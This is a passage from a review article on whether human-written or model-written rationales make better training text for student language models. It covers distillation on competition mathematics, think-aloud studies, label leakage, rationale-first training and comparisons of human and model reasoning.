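After training on QwQ's solutions, the student scored well above the larger ordinary model, and 20 of those solutions were enough to reach 17.1%. After training on the human-written solutions, it scored about the same as it had with prompting. By majority vote, the students trained on the four versions solved 39, 34, 28 and 34 of the 256 problems. Differences that small could be due to chance, but the revisions brought no clear improvement.

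How bad the human results look depends on the measure. With version 1, the student was right on fewer than half as many attempts as the 72-billion-parameter model, but it did almost as well by majority vote. It could evidently find many of the answers, but not reliably. Perhaps many of its attempts went wrong in different ways or never reached an answer, so the wrong answers rarely outvoted the right one.

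The training settings may also have put the human text at a disadvantage. Du and colleagues chose them by trying several on QwQ's 50 solutions, then used the same ones for every other text. Scores depended heavily on the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). The student trained on QwQ's solutions scored 6.5% with a rate ten times higher and 8.5% with one ten times lower, not far from the human results. Choosing settings separately for the human text might have raised its scores, though probably not to 19%.

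### Why the human solutions taught so little

Du and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that people write up a solution after finding it, so they put conclusions before the steps that led to them. A reasoning model might write that angles A and B of a triangle are equal, then that B and C are equal, and then that the triangle is equilateral. A person who already knows that the triangle is equilateral tends to say so first and justify it afterwards.

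Version 4 was meant to correct this but scored no better than version 1. That suggests the order of the steps wasn't the main cause, but reconstructing the reasoning afterwards could still have mattered in other ways. The volunteers put the steps in a plausible order of discovery, which may not have been the actual order. Once they knew the answer, they could rearrange the steps they remembered but couldn't recover the wrong turns they had forgotten.

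Models were no better than people at writing imitations of discovery. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model, to solve the problems as if thinking aloud, with doubts and corrections. They also had it insert mistakes from a wrong solution into a right one and then pretend to notice them. Across five such training datasets, each with thousands of solutions, the student scored between 11.1% and 12.4%. Invented hesitation seems to be of little use whether a person or a model writes it, which fits the view that these texts lack real exploration rather than something peculiar to human thought.

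The tests on QwQ's text support this. Removing its ten most frequent phrases like "But wait..." made almost no difference, and adding "But wait..." to the human solutions didn't help, so the student must have been learning from the text around those phrases. Fifty of QwQ's solutions with wrong answers worked as well as fifty with right ones, so the volunteers' accuracy was no great advantage. Length can't explain the difference either, because QwQ's shorter solutions were shorter on average than any of the four human versions. But the researchers tested the effects of removing phrases and of wrong answers only on QwQ's solutions, and the results might differ for human-written text.

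Their other explanation is that the volunteers wrote in different styles, which makes it hard for a model to learn a consistent way of working from 50 examples. Having a model edit the solutions raised the score from 4.5% to 7.8%, and to 10.0% when the editing model was also given 20 of QwQ's solutions. The researchers credit the more consistent structure, but the editing also added self-checking, removed repetition and, in the second case, cut the average length by more than half. Any of these changes could have helped. Training on 50 solutions from one volunteer would be a fairer test, but the study didn't try it.

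Neither uniform style nor familiarity can be the whole explanation. The ordinary model's solutions were also uniform in style, and there were 50 times as many of them, but training on them got the student only to 12.3%. QwQ's text may have been unusually familiar to a student from the same developers, but the text of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct presumably was too.

The comparison is less informative for small students than the table suggests. When the researchers trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on QwQ's solutions, the 7-billion version scored below the 72-billion-parameter model and the 14-billion version barely passed it. Neither learned to reason at length from so few examples, so neither could serve as a test of whether human text is worse. All of the evidence also comes from competition mathematics, where written solutions probably differ most from the thinking that produced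 them.

The result in medicine is more encouraging. A published case report is also a reconstruction, since the doctors already know the diagnosis when they write it. Wu and colleagues still found that training three medical models on reasons taken from such reports raised their accuracy by an average of 29% relative to their starting accuracy. However, they had far more examples than Du and colleagues, and the student models had reworded them before training. A list of the findings that favour or exclude each diagnosis may also resemble how doctors reach one more closely than a finished proof resembles how a contestant found it.

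Du and colleagues still think carefully prepared human-written reasoning could work, and they released all four versions so others can try. For large-scale training, NVIDIA has relied on models to write the reasoning. Its later dataset *Nemotron-Math* contains 7.5 million solutions written by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

### Recording thoughts as they happen

Psychologists can get closer to the thoughts themselves with think-aloud studies, in which participants say whatever comes into their heads while they work on a problem, and researchers analyse the transcript. The method was prominent in the early years of cognitive science and informed some of the first computer models of problem solving. It then fell out of favour, largely because transcribing and coding the recordings took so long that many studies had only a few participants.

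Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, used language models to get round this. They had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, with three minutes for each of ten problems. A voice detector checked every 20 seconds and prompted anyone who had gone quiet to say more. A speech recognition model transcribed the recordings, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each transcript into a diagram of the combinations the player had considered. Two of the researchers needed over eight hours to code 50 transcripts by hand, and at that pace the full set would have taken 816 hours. Claude coded the full set in under two hours for $74, though it agreed with the researchers somewhat less than they agreed with each other.

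If talking changed how people reason, the transcripts would be a poor record of ordinary thinking. To check, Wurgaft and colleagues had another 60 people play without having to speak. They solved 53% of their problems, while the people thinking aloud solved 49% of the same ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Speaking slowed people down from 118 to 125 seconds per problem but didn't noticeably change which problems they found hard, which suggests that they were reasoning in much the same way. The researchers also cite an earlier analysis of 94 studies that found no evidence that thinking aloud alters behaviour.

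The transcripts show how players searched for an answer, which written solutions leave out. Players considered more combinations on the problems they failed than on the ones they solved. They set themselves an intermediate goal, such as "Can I make 12?", on only 9% of problems, but they succeeded 65% of the time when they set exactly one, compared with 53% when they set none. On problems that could only be solved by dividing, 47% of those who failed had never tried division.

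*Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) found that such transcripts also contain information that people's decisions don't. In the study, 72 people thought aloud while choosing between gambles. A large Llama model then wrote small programs to predict each person's choices, either from earlier choices alone or from those choices and the transcript. Adding the transcript made the programs fit new choices better for 43 of the 72 people, and the average improvement was significant. It also changed how the best program worked for 50 of the 72. For example, some programs now calculated an overall value for each gamble first instead of comparing the two gambles directly. The Llama model only read the transcripts in its prompt, so this doesn't show what a student model would learn from training on them.

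### From transcripts to training text

Think-aloud transcripts would have drawbacks as training text. Wurgaft and colleagues discarded 1,240 of their 6,400 recordings because the player had said nothing relevant. People who do talk still leave well-practised steps unsaid, as Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, which compares 1,346 human think-aloud transcripts with 450 model-written ones on the same 30 problems. For example, a player who says "three eights" doesn't explain how they know that this makes 24. A small student model may need that step in writing, as it does when a human-written solution is too terse.

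In the same comparison, Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for 28 elements of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts or checking a step. Every element that appeared in the human transcripts also appeared in the models' text, usually more often. So if a student model can't learn from people's reasoning, it's unlikely to be because people use methods that no model has.

People's failed attempts could be a bigger problem. QwQ's wrong solutions made good training text, but they may have been more orderly than people's. On a scale from 0 to 2 for logical coherence, adjusted for length, the human transcripts averaged 1.81 when the answer was right and 1.02 when it was wrong. For the models, the difference was only 0.18. Discarding people's failures would avoid the incoherence, but in the Game of 24 it would also discard the transcripts with the most searching.

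Collecting people's reasoning is less expensive than it might seem. Wurgaft and colleagues paid each of 640 participants $6.35, plus ten cents for every problem solved. They had 4,947 usable transcripts after exclusions, so the basic pay was about 82 cents per transcript. A researcher could train one small student on these transcripts and another on the bare solutions to the same problems, much as Gandhi and colleagues did with their search programs. This would test whether people's recorded reasoning teaches more than their written solutions.

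A search found no language models fine-tuned on transcripts of people thinking aloud. Model-written imitations may be a poor substitute, because GPT-4.1's imitations of chemistry students in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) were too coherent, wordy and confident.

The nearest case uses data from online shoppers, who installed a browser plugin that recorded their actions and collected their reasons at the time (*OPeRA*, 2025). *Customer-R1* (2025) used part of this data to train a model to predict a shopper's next action and give a reason for it. The data covered 5,856 actions by 49 people, but the shoppers had explained only 207 of those actions, or about 3.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the missing reasons after seeing the web page, the action the shopper had taken and some examples from real users. Most of the reasons in the training data were therefore label-conditioned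 rationales, in which Claude guessed why a shopper had taken a known action.

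## Whether either kind of rationale improves labels

Human-written rationales can produce more accurate labels than model-written ones, or the reverse, even when neither improves on training with labels alone. Suppose a student gets 70% of its labels right after training on human-written explanations, 75% after training on model-written ones, and 80% after training on labels alone (invented figures). Anyone who only wanted correct labels should then leave out both kinds of explanation. Chandra and colleagues couldn't have detected this because they trained no student on final answers alone.

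In studies that do include such a student, the effect of rationales depends heavily on the task. Rationales help greatly with arithmetic, but they often make no difference or do harm on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review or deciding whether two questions mean the same thing.

### Explanations as part of the input

Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, compared human-written explanations, model-written explanations and no explanations on the same data, and both kinds seemed to help. They used two natural language inference datasets that already had human explanations. They took 840 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, divided equally among the three labels. The other dataset, HealthFC, has 750 health claims, each with evidence from medical research and an expert verdict of supported, refuted or not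 enough information. Four language models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama3-70B, wrote new one-sentence explanations, with or without four human examples in the prompt.

The researchers then fine-tuned four BERT-type classifiers, which label text but don't generate it. They trained each on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this over five splits. They also prompted three larger models (GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3) without training them. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding explanations. The range covers the four models that wrote explanations and the two kinds of prompt. The figures in the human-written column come from subtracting one of the study's published differences from another.

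| Classifier and dataset | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, e-SNLI | +29.0 | +8.3 to +19.4 |
| Fine-tuned, HealthFC | +2.8 | +3.7 to +7.0 |
| Prompted, e-SNLI | +15.5 | −15.5 to −7.1 |
| Prompted, HealthFC | −9.0 | −7.6 to +5.2 |

For the fine-tuned classifiers, every kind of explanation helped on both datasets. People's were better on e-SNLI, and models' were slightly better on HealthFC.

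But these classifiers never learned to produce explanations. In both the training and test items, the researchers appended to each hypothesis or claim an explanation written by someone who knew the correct label. Such an explanation can reveal that label, which is called label leakage.

One HealthFC claim is that masks reduce coronavirus infections when many people wear them, and the correct label is "supported". Although the prompt included an instruction not to hint at the label, Llama3-70B wrote that the claim "is supported by the evidence", and a Mistral model began with "The first sentence supports the claim". A classifier can learn to predict the label from such words without using the evidence.

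Even an unreliable clue can be worth a lot. Suppose that three labels are equally common, and that the word "supports" appears in 60% of explanations for the first label but only 5% of explanations for the other two (invented figures again). When the word appears, the probability of the first label is:

p(first label | "supports") = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05 + 0.05) ≈ 86%

Without the clue it would be 33%, so the classifier has gained 53 points of certainty from one word.

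People's explanations in e-SNLI can leak the label in less obvious ways. In one pair, a man leans against a pay phone reading a paper, and the hypothesis is that he is standing and holding a newspaper. The human explanation is "If the man is reading a paper, he is reading a newspaper", which nobody would write to explain a contradiction. Many of the stock patterns that Wiegreffe and Marasović describe in e-SNLI fit only one label. Unlike the models, the crowd workers were not told to hide the label. That difference may account for some of the human advantage on e-SNLI, which was between 10 and 21 points for the fine-tuned classifiers.

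Dhaini and colleagues also tried attaching randomly chosen explanations, which worked less well than the real ones. This rules out the possibility that any extra text would help, but not leakage, since an explanation from a different item will often point to the wrong label.

Oddly, explanations written by people who knew the answer made the prompted models less accurate on e-SNLI. The researchers suggest that the explanations clashed with the models' own reasoning, whereas the fine-tuned classifiers had learned to use them. The instructions may also have contributed. They called for a sentence that "directly connects" the premise to the hypothesis without revealing the label, and such a sentence could make a contradiction sound like an entailment.

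A company with new, unlabelled items cannot get explanations that depend on the right answer. A more useful test would have the explaining model write without seeing the label, at least for the test items. Until someone runs that test, we can learn little from these results about whether rationales make a student model better at labelling.

### Eighteen tasks with the rationale first

This kind of leakage can't help a student that must write its own rationale at test time, because it is given only the question. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained Llama-2-7B this way on 18 datasets, with 20,000 examples for each. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and they kept only those that led to the right answer. They trained a second copy of the student on the labels alone, with the same settings. At test time, each student answered every question ten times, and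 its most common answer counted.

Accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 datasets when the student trained on rationales. It rose by more than 40 points on all four sets of arithmetic problems, including 50.9 points on GSM8K, and rose on two sets of science exam questions. It fell by 9.2 points on QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and by 0.2 points on CR, where the task is to classify customer reviews as positive or negative.

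The arithmetic gain is large partly because the label-only task is hard. Unlike deciding whether a review is positive, these problems require several steps of calculation, and a student trained only on final answers has to produce the result without writing down the intermediate numbers.

The harm on other tasks was fairly robust. Searching over learning rates and training lengths only reduced the drop on QQP to 4.7 points. Performance on some tasks still fell when the researchers used other student models, including one with 13 billion parameters, or had Llama-3.1-70B or GPT-4o mini write the rationales.

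Zhu and colleagues tested whether the delay before the label had lowered accuracy by replacing the rationales for three tasks with meaningless placeholder tokens of about the same length. Accuracy returned to roughly the label-only level, so the content of the rationales must have caused the drop. They then read 100 of the rationale-trained student's wrong answers to questions that the label-trained student got right. In 57 the reasoning made no sense, in 18 it missed the point of the question, and in 23 it only restated the problem. In the other two the answer contradicted the reasoning.

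Some of these mistakes look reasonable. One news item reports that Sun Microsystems is postponing a conference for its users. The student reasoned that the story was about a company's decisions and chose "business", but the dataset's label is "science and technology". Another task sorts questions by the type of answer they need. The student labelled a question about Willie Davis's baseball position "entity", but the dataset files positions under "human beings". Such labels depend on conventions that a student can learn from thousands of labelled examples, and a rationale based on the ordinary meaning of the words may lead it to a different label.

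### Predicting where rationales will help

Zhu and colleagues think the difficulty of the task decides whether rationales help. One of their measures of difficulty is the accuracy of the student trained on labels alone, and they fit a straight line to the results:

change in accuracy ≈ 0.673 − 0.803 · (label-only accuracy)

The plus sign in the printed formula must be a typo, since it would predict the biggest gains on the easiest tasks. With a minus sign, the formula predicts no change at a label-only accuracy of about 84% (0.673 / 0.803). A student with 40% label-only accuracy should gain about 35 points, and one with 95% should lose about 9.

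This rule of thumb is useful, but it may overstate the importance of difficulty. The gain is the rationale-trained score minus the label-only score, so the label-only score is part of both quantities being correlated. If that score is low by chance, the gain will look larger. The four arithmetic datasets also have by far the largest gains, and they differ from the others in kind as well as difficulty. The length of the rationales that Llama-2 wrote before training predicted the gains less well than label-only accuracy did (a correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.93), and the length of GPT-3.5's rationales didn't predict them at all.

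The study also measured calibration, which is whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A student's confidence was the share of its ten attempts that gave the chosen answer. The researchers grouped the N test answers by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error, where n is the number of answers in a group:

ECE = Σ (n / N) · |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

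Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A student model that is 90% confident in every answer but right only 60% of the time has a calibration error of 0.30. Training on labels alone tends to produce overconfident students, and rationales reduced the error on 12 of the 18 datasets. On GSM8K, it fell from 0.581 to 0.037.

Improvements in calibration closely followed improvements in accuracy, with a correlation of 0.97. Zhu and colleagues attribute both to task difficulty, but part of the correlation is arithmetical. If a student is overconfident in every group, its calibration error is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so any gain in accuracy reduces the error by the same amount unless confidence changes too. The fitted line also predicts slightly better calibration for tasks where accuracy falls by up to about 6 points. Someone who wants to send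 a student's doubtful answers to a person for checking might accept lower accuracy in exchange for better calibration.

### Keeping the label from being drowned out

In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) tested more ways of combining rationales with labels. They collected 34 Chinese datasets covering 11 kinds of task, and a Tencent model, given the correct labels, wrote about 250,000 rationales for them. The students were Qwen1.5 models of several sizes. The table shows average accuracy (or F1 for some datasets) on five kinds of task: reading comprehension, detecting a writer's stance, sorting texts by topic, Chinese linguistics, and reading comprehension that needs common sense.

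| Training | 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Rationale then label | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Label then rationale | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Two tasks, loss averaged over all tokens | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Two tasks, separate averages for labels and rationales | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Only the last method beat training on labels alone at every size. It differs from the other two-task method in how it weights tokens. If a label has 2 tokens and its rationale has 148, averaging the loss over all 150 gives the label about 1.3% of the weight, so the student can reduce its loss much more by imitating the rationale's wording than by getting the label right. The last method averages the loss over each part separately and adds the two averages, which gives the label half of the weight. When the researchers tried other divisions, an equal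 split usually worked best.

This may explain why label-first training did badly here but well for Wadhwa and colleagues, whose rationales averaged only 36 tokens and so outweighed the labels less. Consistent with this, label-first training hurt Shi and colleagues' 7- and 32-billion-parameter students most on the task with the longest rationales. But the smallest student shows no such trend, and the two studies also differ in language and type of task.

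Even the successful method mainly helped the smallest student model. That model's score rose from 56.6 to 62.8 on reading that needs common sense and from 57.8 to 64.7 on linguistics, but only from 91.6 to 92.1 on sorting by topic. The 7-billion-parameter student gained less than a point on every task, which would hardly justify the cost of generating the rationales.

Students trained by this method did worse when they wrote a rationale before answering. The smallest scored 65.5 that way, compared with 77.0 when it gave the label at once. The gap narrowed to 3.7 points at 32 billion parameters. Annotators examined 400 cases in which the 7-billion-parameter student was right without a rationale and wrong with one. Most of the errors came from misunderstanding part of the text, and few came from faulty logic. Shi and colleagues argue that these tasks usually depend on one or two key phrases,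 so a rationale that goes through the whole text creates extra chances to misread something.

Rationales helped more on kinds of task the student hadn't trained on. The researchers trained students on ten kinds of task and tested them on the eleventh. In reading comprehension, the smallest student scored 15.0 before training, 28.2 after training on labels, and 39.4 after training on labels and rationales. In linguistics, its scores were 7.7, 26.9 and 41.1. The 7-billion-parameter student again gained little from adding rationales, going from 80.8 to 81.4 in reading comprehension and from 52.4 to 53.2 in linguistics. These are single runs, but the smallest student's gains are too large to dismiss easily, and they are the best evidence here that rationales can help a small student outside arithmetic.

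Wrong labels can spoil rationales written this way. As a test, the researchers told the model that the questions "What's the meaning of lily?" and "What does lily mean?" didn't match. It first wrote that they have the same meaning, but then that the difference in wording might matter in some wider context. A student trained on a dataset with many labelling errors would learn to produce arguments like this.

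### More convincing rationales

If rationales do harm because they are poor, better rationales should do less harm. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on search results in *Beyond Polarization*. The student reads a query and one passage and judges whether the passage is relevant. Passages are then ranked by the probability the student gives to "true". The measure, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top of the first ten.

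The researchers trained seven Qwen models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, either on the judgements alone or on the judgements with a rationale before each one. One set of rationales came from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and the other from Gemini-3-Pro. Annotators compared 200 pairs of rationales and preferred Gemini's 70% of the time. For a query about disability claims approved after a hearing, R1's rationale rambles before concluding that the passage covers only first applications. Gemini's rationale states what the query requires, what the passage provides and where they differ.

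People found Gemini's rationales more convincing than R1's, but students trained on Gemini's did worse in 14 of the 21 combinations of student and test set. Training on judgements alone beat training with either kind of rationale in 20 of the 21. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on one standard test, the scores were 71.2 without rationales, 66.4 with R1's and 64.2 with Gemini's.

Ranking requires finer distinctions than labelling, because two passages can both deserve the label "true" while one is clearly better. When Chen and colleagues added reinforcement learning, the students that wrote rationales matched or beat those that answered directly at true-or-false judgements in eight of nine cases, but their rankings were still worse. The researchers think that putting the evidence into words loses fine distinctions. In support, they trained a student to state its judgement both before and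 after the rationale. Ranking by the first judgement scored 72.7 on the same test, and ranking by the second scored 68.2. Training without rationales scored 71.2, so the damage seems to come mainly from reading the score after a rationale rather than from having trained on one.

### Why results from prompts may not carry over

Some studies compare human-written and model-written rationales by putting them in a prompt as worked examples, without training a model. *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (Itoku, Theil and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude models this way at Amazon, on deciding whether one concept is essential to another, such as whether mentoring a colleague requires verbal communication. With ten examples in the prompt, all four model versions did better with model-written rationales than with human-written ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its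 standard mode had an F1 of 0.83 with the model-written examples and 0.68 with the human-written ones. But it scored 0.86 with detailed instructions and no examples, so ten rationales of either kind lowered its score.

The comparison was also uneven. The human rationale that Itoku and colleagues print for the mentoring example is one sentence, while the model-written one is a long analysis in five parts. The researchers generated six model-written candidates for each example and used validation tests to choose the most effective one, but did nothing similar for the human-written rationales.

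Fine-tuning may also give a different result for more general reasons. Examples in a prompt leave the model's parameters unchanged, and their content may have little effect on a large model, as Chochlakis and colleagues found with scrambled examples. In fine-tuning, the student has to imitate the text, which is harder when the wording is long or unfamiliar. A detailed five-part analysis might therefore help a large model that only reads it in a prompt but be too much for a small one to imitate. In Dhaini and colleagues' experiments, the same model-written explanations raised the accuracy of fine-tuned classifiers on e-SNLI but lowered that of prompted models.

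### The comparisons side by side

The table below lists the main comparisons in which researchers trained a model. Measures differ between rows, so the figures are comparable only within a row. A blank cell means the comparison did not include that condition.

Of the studies in the table, only those by Yang, Dhaini and Pang and their colleagues compare human-written rationales, model-written rationales and bare labels. Yang and colleagues used very brief annotations as their human text. Dhaini and colleagues supplied the explanations as input. Pang and colleagues followed the rationales with reinforcement learning on a much larger set of labels. No study in the table makes this comparison with full human-written rationales, supervised fine-tuning alone, and a student that receives no explanation at test time.

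| Study and task | Student | Training format | No rationales | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, hate speech (SBIC) | Flan-T5-large, 0.8 billion | Label then rationale | 81.7% | 83.5% | 85.2% |
| Dhaini and colleagues, e-SNLI | Four BERT-type classifiers, 0.1–0.2 billion | Explanation as input | Baseline | +29.0 points | +8.3 to +19.4 points |
| Dhaini and colleagues, HealthFC | The same four | Explanation as input | Baseline | +2.8 points | +3.7 to +7.0 points |
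| Pang and colleagues, matching figures (F1) | Qwen3-8B | Rationale then label, then reinforcement learning | 77.1 | 82.3 | 83.6 |
| DiSorbo and colleagues, exceptions (gap from people in points, lower is better) | GPT-4o, size undisclosed | Label then rationale | 29.3 | 15.9 | |
| DiSorbo and colleagues, the same task | Gemini 2.5 Flash, size undisclosed | Label then rationale | 16.2 | 21.9 | |
| Chandra and colleagues, MATH (better of two model-written sets) | Gemma-2-2B | Rationale then answer | | 17% | 23% |
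| Chandra and colleagues, MATH (better of two model-written sets) | Llama-3.1-8B | Rationale then answer | | 19% | 23% |
| Ren and colleagues, GSM8K | Mistral-7B | Rationale then answer | | 43.4% | 59.7% |
| Du and colleagues, competition mathematics | Qwen2.5-32B | Rationale then answer | | 5.5% | 19.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues, GSM8K | Llama-2-7B | Rationale then answer | Baseline | | +50.9 points |
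| Zhu and colleagues, QQP | Llama-2-7B | Rationale then label | Baseline | | −9.2 points |
| Shi and colleagues, five Chinese tasks | Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion | Rationale then label | 73.4 | | 61.3 |
| Shi and colleagues, five Chinese tasks | Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion | Two tasks, separate averages | 73.4 | | 77.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, ranking passages (NDCG@10) | Qwen3-8B | Rationale then label | 71.2 | | 64.2 to 66.4 |

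## Whether the trained model reasons like a person

A student model can give the same labels as people without reasoning as they do. Sometimes only the labels matter. But a model that stands in for shoppers in market research, or for pupils in a trial of tutoring software, should also reach its answers roughly as those people would.

When researchers call a model's reasoning human-like, they may mean that it sounds like a person, cites the reasons people cite, or takes the steps people take. Suppose a shopper rejects a Korean sunscreen because it is too expensive to use every day. A model might write "Honestly, not for me, I've never got on with Korean skincare", which sounds human but gives the wrong reason. It might instead write "The cost is a barrier to daily application", which gives the right reason in words few shoppers would use. Neither sentence shows whether the model followed the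 same steps as the shopper, who may have liked the texture, then noticed the price and compared it with the bottle at home.

### Measuring human-likeness

To test whether text sounds human, researchers can ask readers to pick out the model's, or compare features such as length and vocabulary. To test whether a model cites people's reasons, they have to identify the reasons in each text and compare them item by item. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, did this with 94 women in India, who rated three sunscreens and explained their ratings. Language models coded the explanations for seven kinds of reason, such as price or trust in the product's claims. One of the study's measures is the overlap between the person's reasons and the model's:

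overlap = (reasons that both cite) / (reasons that either cites)

If a shopper cites price and texture and the model cites price and Korean origin, the overlap is 1/3, or one shared reason out of three. People's coded reasons substantially improved predictions of how likely they were to buy. Reasons from prompted models were less dependable. They often sounded plausible but repeated selling points from the product description instead of what had attracted or deterred that person. However, the women explained their ratings afterwards, so their own reasons may be partly justifications.

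Testing whether a model reasons through the same steps as a person is harder, because it requires a record of people's thoughts as they had them, such as a think-aloud transcript. Researchers can then compare what people and models try first, where they get stuck and which mistakes they make. Even a close match would only show that the model writes similar steps, which may not be what produced its answer.

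Most studies use cheaper scores. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. It then combines the share of the model's text that this sequence covers (P) with the share of the human text (R):

ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

If a person writes "the price is too high for daily use" and a model writes "the price is not too high for daily use", the word-overlap score is 0.94, even though the sentences have opposite meanings. The model would score zero for "I'd never pay that much every day", which gives the same reason as the person but shares none of the words.

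Embedding similarity handles paraphrase better but can still miss which answer an explanation supports. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) used VariErr, a natural language inference dataset in which four annotators label and explain each sentence pair. The average similarity between explanations of the same sentence pair was 0.53 when all four annotators chose the same label and 0.49 when they split two against two. A third of the annotator pairs on a split item still agree, but correcting for them would lower the 0.49 only to about 0.47. Explanations of opposite answers mention the same people and events, so they score almost as high as explanations of the same answer.

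These measures compare finished texts, so they mostly test whether a model sounds human and mentions the same things people do. For example, DiSorbo and colleagues found near-perfect similarity after fine-tuning, but this doesn't show the order in which the people or the model considered each point.

### Models that imitate students

*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, by Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, compares a model's text with what ten university students said as they thought aloud while solving chemistry problems in tutoring software. The students produced 630 utterances, each followed by a step that the software marked right or wrong. The researchers prompted GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the student's next utterance. In one condition the prompt included only the student's previous utterance, and in the other it also included the problem, the student's earlier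 entries and the software's feedback.

The embedding similarity between the model's utterances and the real ones averaged 0.16 with the short context and 0.19 with the longer one. Those figures seem low, but the study didn't measure how similar another student's utterances would have been at the same point, and that similarity might also have been low.

The differences in style are more informative. GPT-4.1's utterances were much longer than the students' and had longer sentences. After a student said "Two atoms", the model generated an introduction to a step-by-step explanation, then reconstructed the problem and solved it. When a student asked only for the second hint, the model again explained the whole solution. Its utterances were also more similar to the preceding context than the students' real next utterances were, by 0.22, or by 0.44 with the longer context. Part of the 0.44 gap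 may be repetition, because the longer context included the problem and the model tended to restate it.

GPT-4.1 was also too confident in the students. When the researchers asked for the probability that a student would get the next step right, it gave an average of 69% with the short context and 83% with the longer one, but the students were right only about 36% of the time. Its estimates hardly distinguished the steps they got right from the ones they got wrong. When it had to answer yes or no, it overestimated their success by only 6 points with the short context and 20 with the longer one, so some of the overconfidence came from asking for a probability.

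WizardLM-2-7B, a small open model, showed the same patterns. The prompts didn't describe how novices talk, and a fuller description might have helped. The researchers suspect models learned to explain from polished expert solutions, which leave out hesitation and misunderstanding. They think realistic imitation will probably require fine-tuning on think-aloud data.

### Comparing the steps

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li and colleagues' study and the source of the think-aloud comparison discussed earlier, comes closer to testing whether models follow the same steps as people. It covers 192,212 reasoning traces from 18 models, but it compares models directly with people on only the 30 problems that both attempted. Ten were story problems with definite answers, ten involved diagnosing and fixing something, and ten were open-ended cases.

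One problem was about a friend who takes a day or two to answer texts but is attentive in person. A participant and the model Olmo-3-7B both concluded that the two friends had different communication styles. The participant said the slow replies hurt "because timely texting is important to me" and wondered whether the friendship was meeting their needs. The model wrote as an outside observer, referring to "the user" and working through the facts and possible diagnoses in order, at more than twice the length.

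After adjusting for length, only two of the 28 elements of reasoning that GPT-4.1 scored were noticeably more common in the human transcripts: awareness of one's circumstances, including other people (0.62 against 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 2), and awareness of one's own knowledge and limits (0.86 against 0.80). The gap was much larger for putting steps in sequence, which was more common in the model transcripts (an average of 1.82 against 1.09).

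People and models also responded differently to uncertainty. People commented more on their own limits and kept closer track of their goals on open-ended cases than on story problems, while models did less of both. Models also checked their work much less when a problem had no definite answer, while people checked about as often either way. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to check from training that rewards verifiable answers.

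Models and people also ordered their steps differently. On diagnosis problems, models most often began by reasoning forward from the facts towards a solution, as 45% of the traces in the larger collection did. People most often began by picking out the relevant features, and so did the models' more successful traces. This is the best evidence here that models and people take different steps, although a single model labelled all the steps and the comparison was between people's speech and models' writing.

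Neither Borchers and colleagues nor Li and colleagues trained a model. But at least six of the fifteen models that Li and colleagues compared with people were distilled students, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on text from its R1 model. The elements of reasoning had almost the same order of frequency in every model (a rank correlation of 0.92), so the distilled students don't seem to reason differently from the other models. The comparison included no matching students trained on human text, so it can't show whether human rationales would have changed this.

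*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) describes models fine-tuned to simulate online shoppers, using real shoppers' actions and reasons that a language model had made up for them. Removing these reasons from the training data made most models notably worse at predicting what shoppers would do next. The researchers stress that they used the reasons to improve predictions, not to reproduce how shoppers think, and that real think-aloud data would be better for reproducing shoppers' thinking. Training on made-up reasons can evidently make a model act more like people even if those aren't the reasons people had.

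### When people disagree

People often reason differently about the same item, so "how people reason" is not a single target. Researchers use the term "human label variation" for cases where annotators give different labels that can each be defended.

Hong and colleagues discuss a sentence pair in which the first sentence describes an author who starts with hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and with ideas about what evidence would support or contradict them. According to the second sentence, the hunches weren't realistic. One annotator chose "neutral" because "It is not clear how realistic the hypotheses were." Another chose "contradiction", arguing that the hunches could be realistic because the author offers potential evidence for them. Eight annotators from two datasets split evenly between the two labels. A majority vote would discard a reasonable answer, and training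 a student model on either explanation alone would leave out the other side of the disagreement.

Annotators also differ in how often they draw on general knowledge. In LiveNLI, one of the datasets, one annotator did so in 54% of explanations, and two others did so in 20% and 16%. A model that reproduced people's reasoning would need to reproduce this variation as well as the most common answer.

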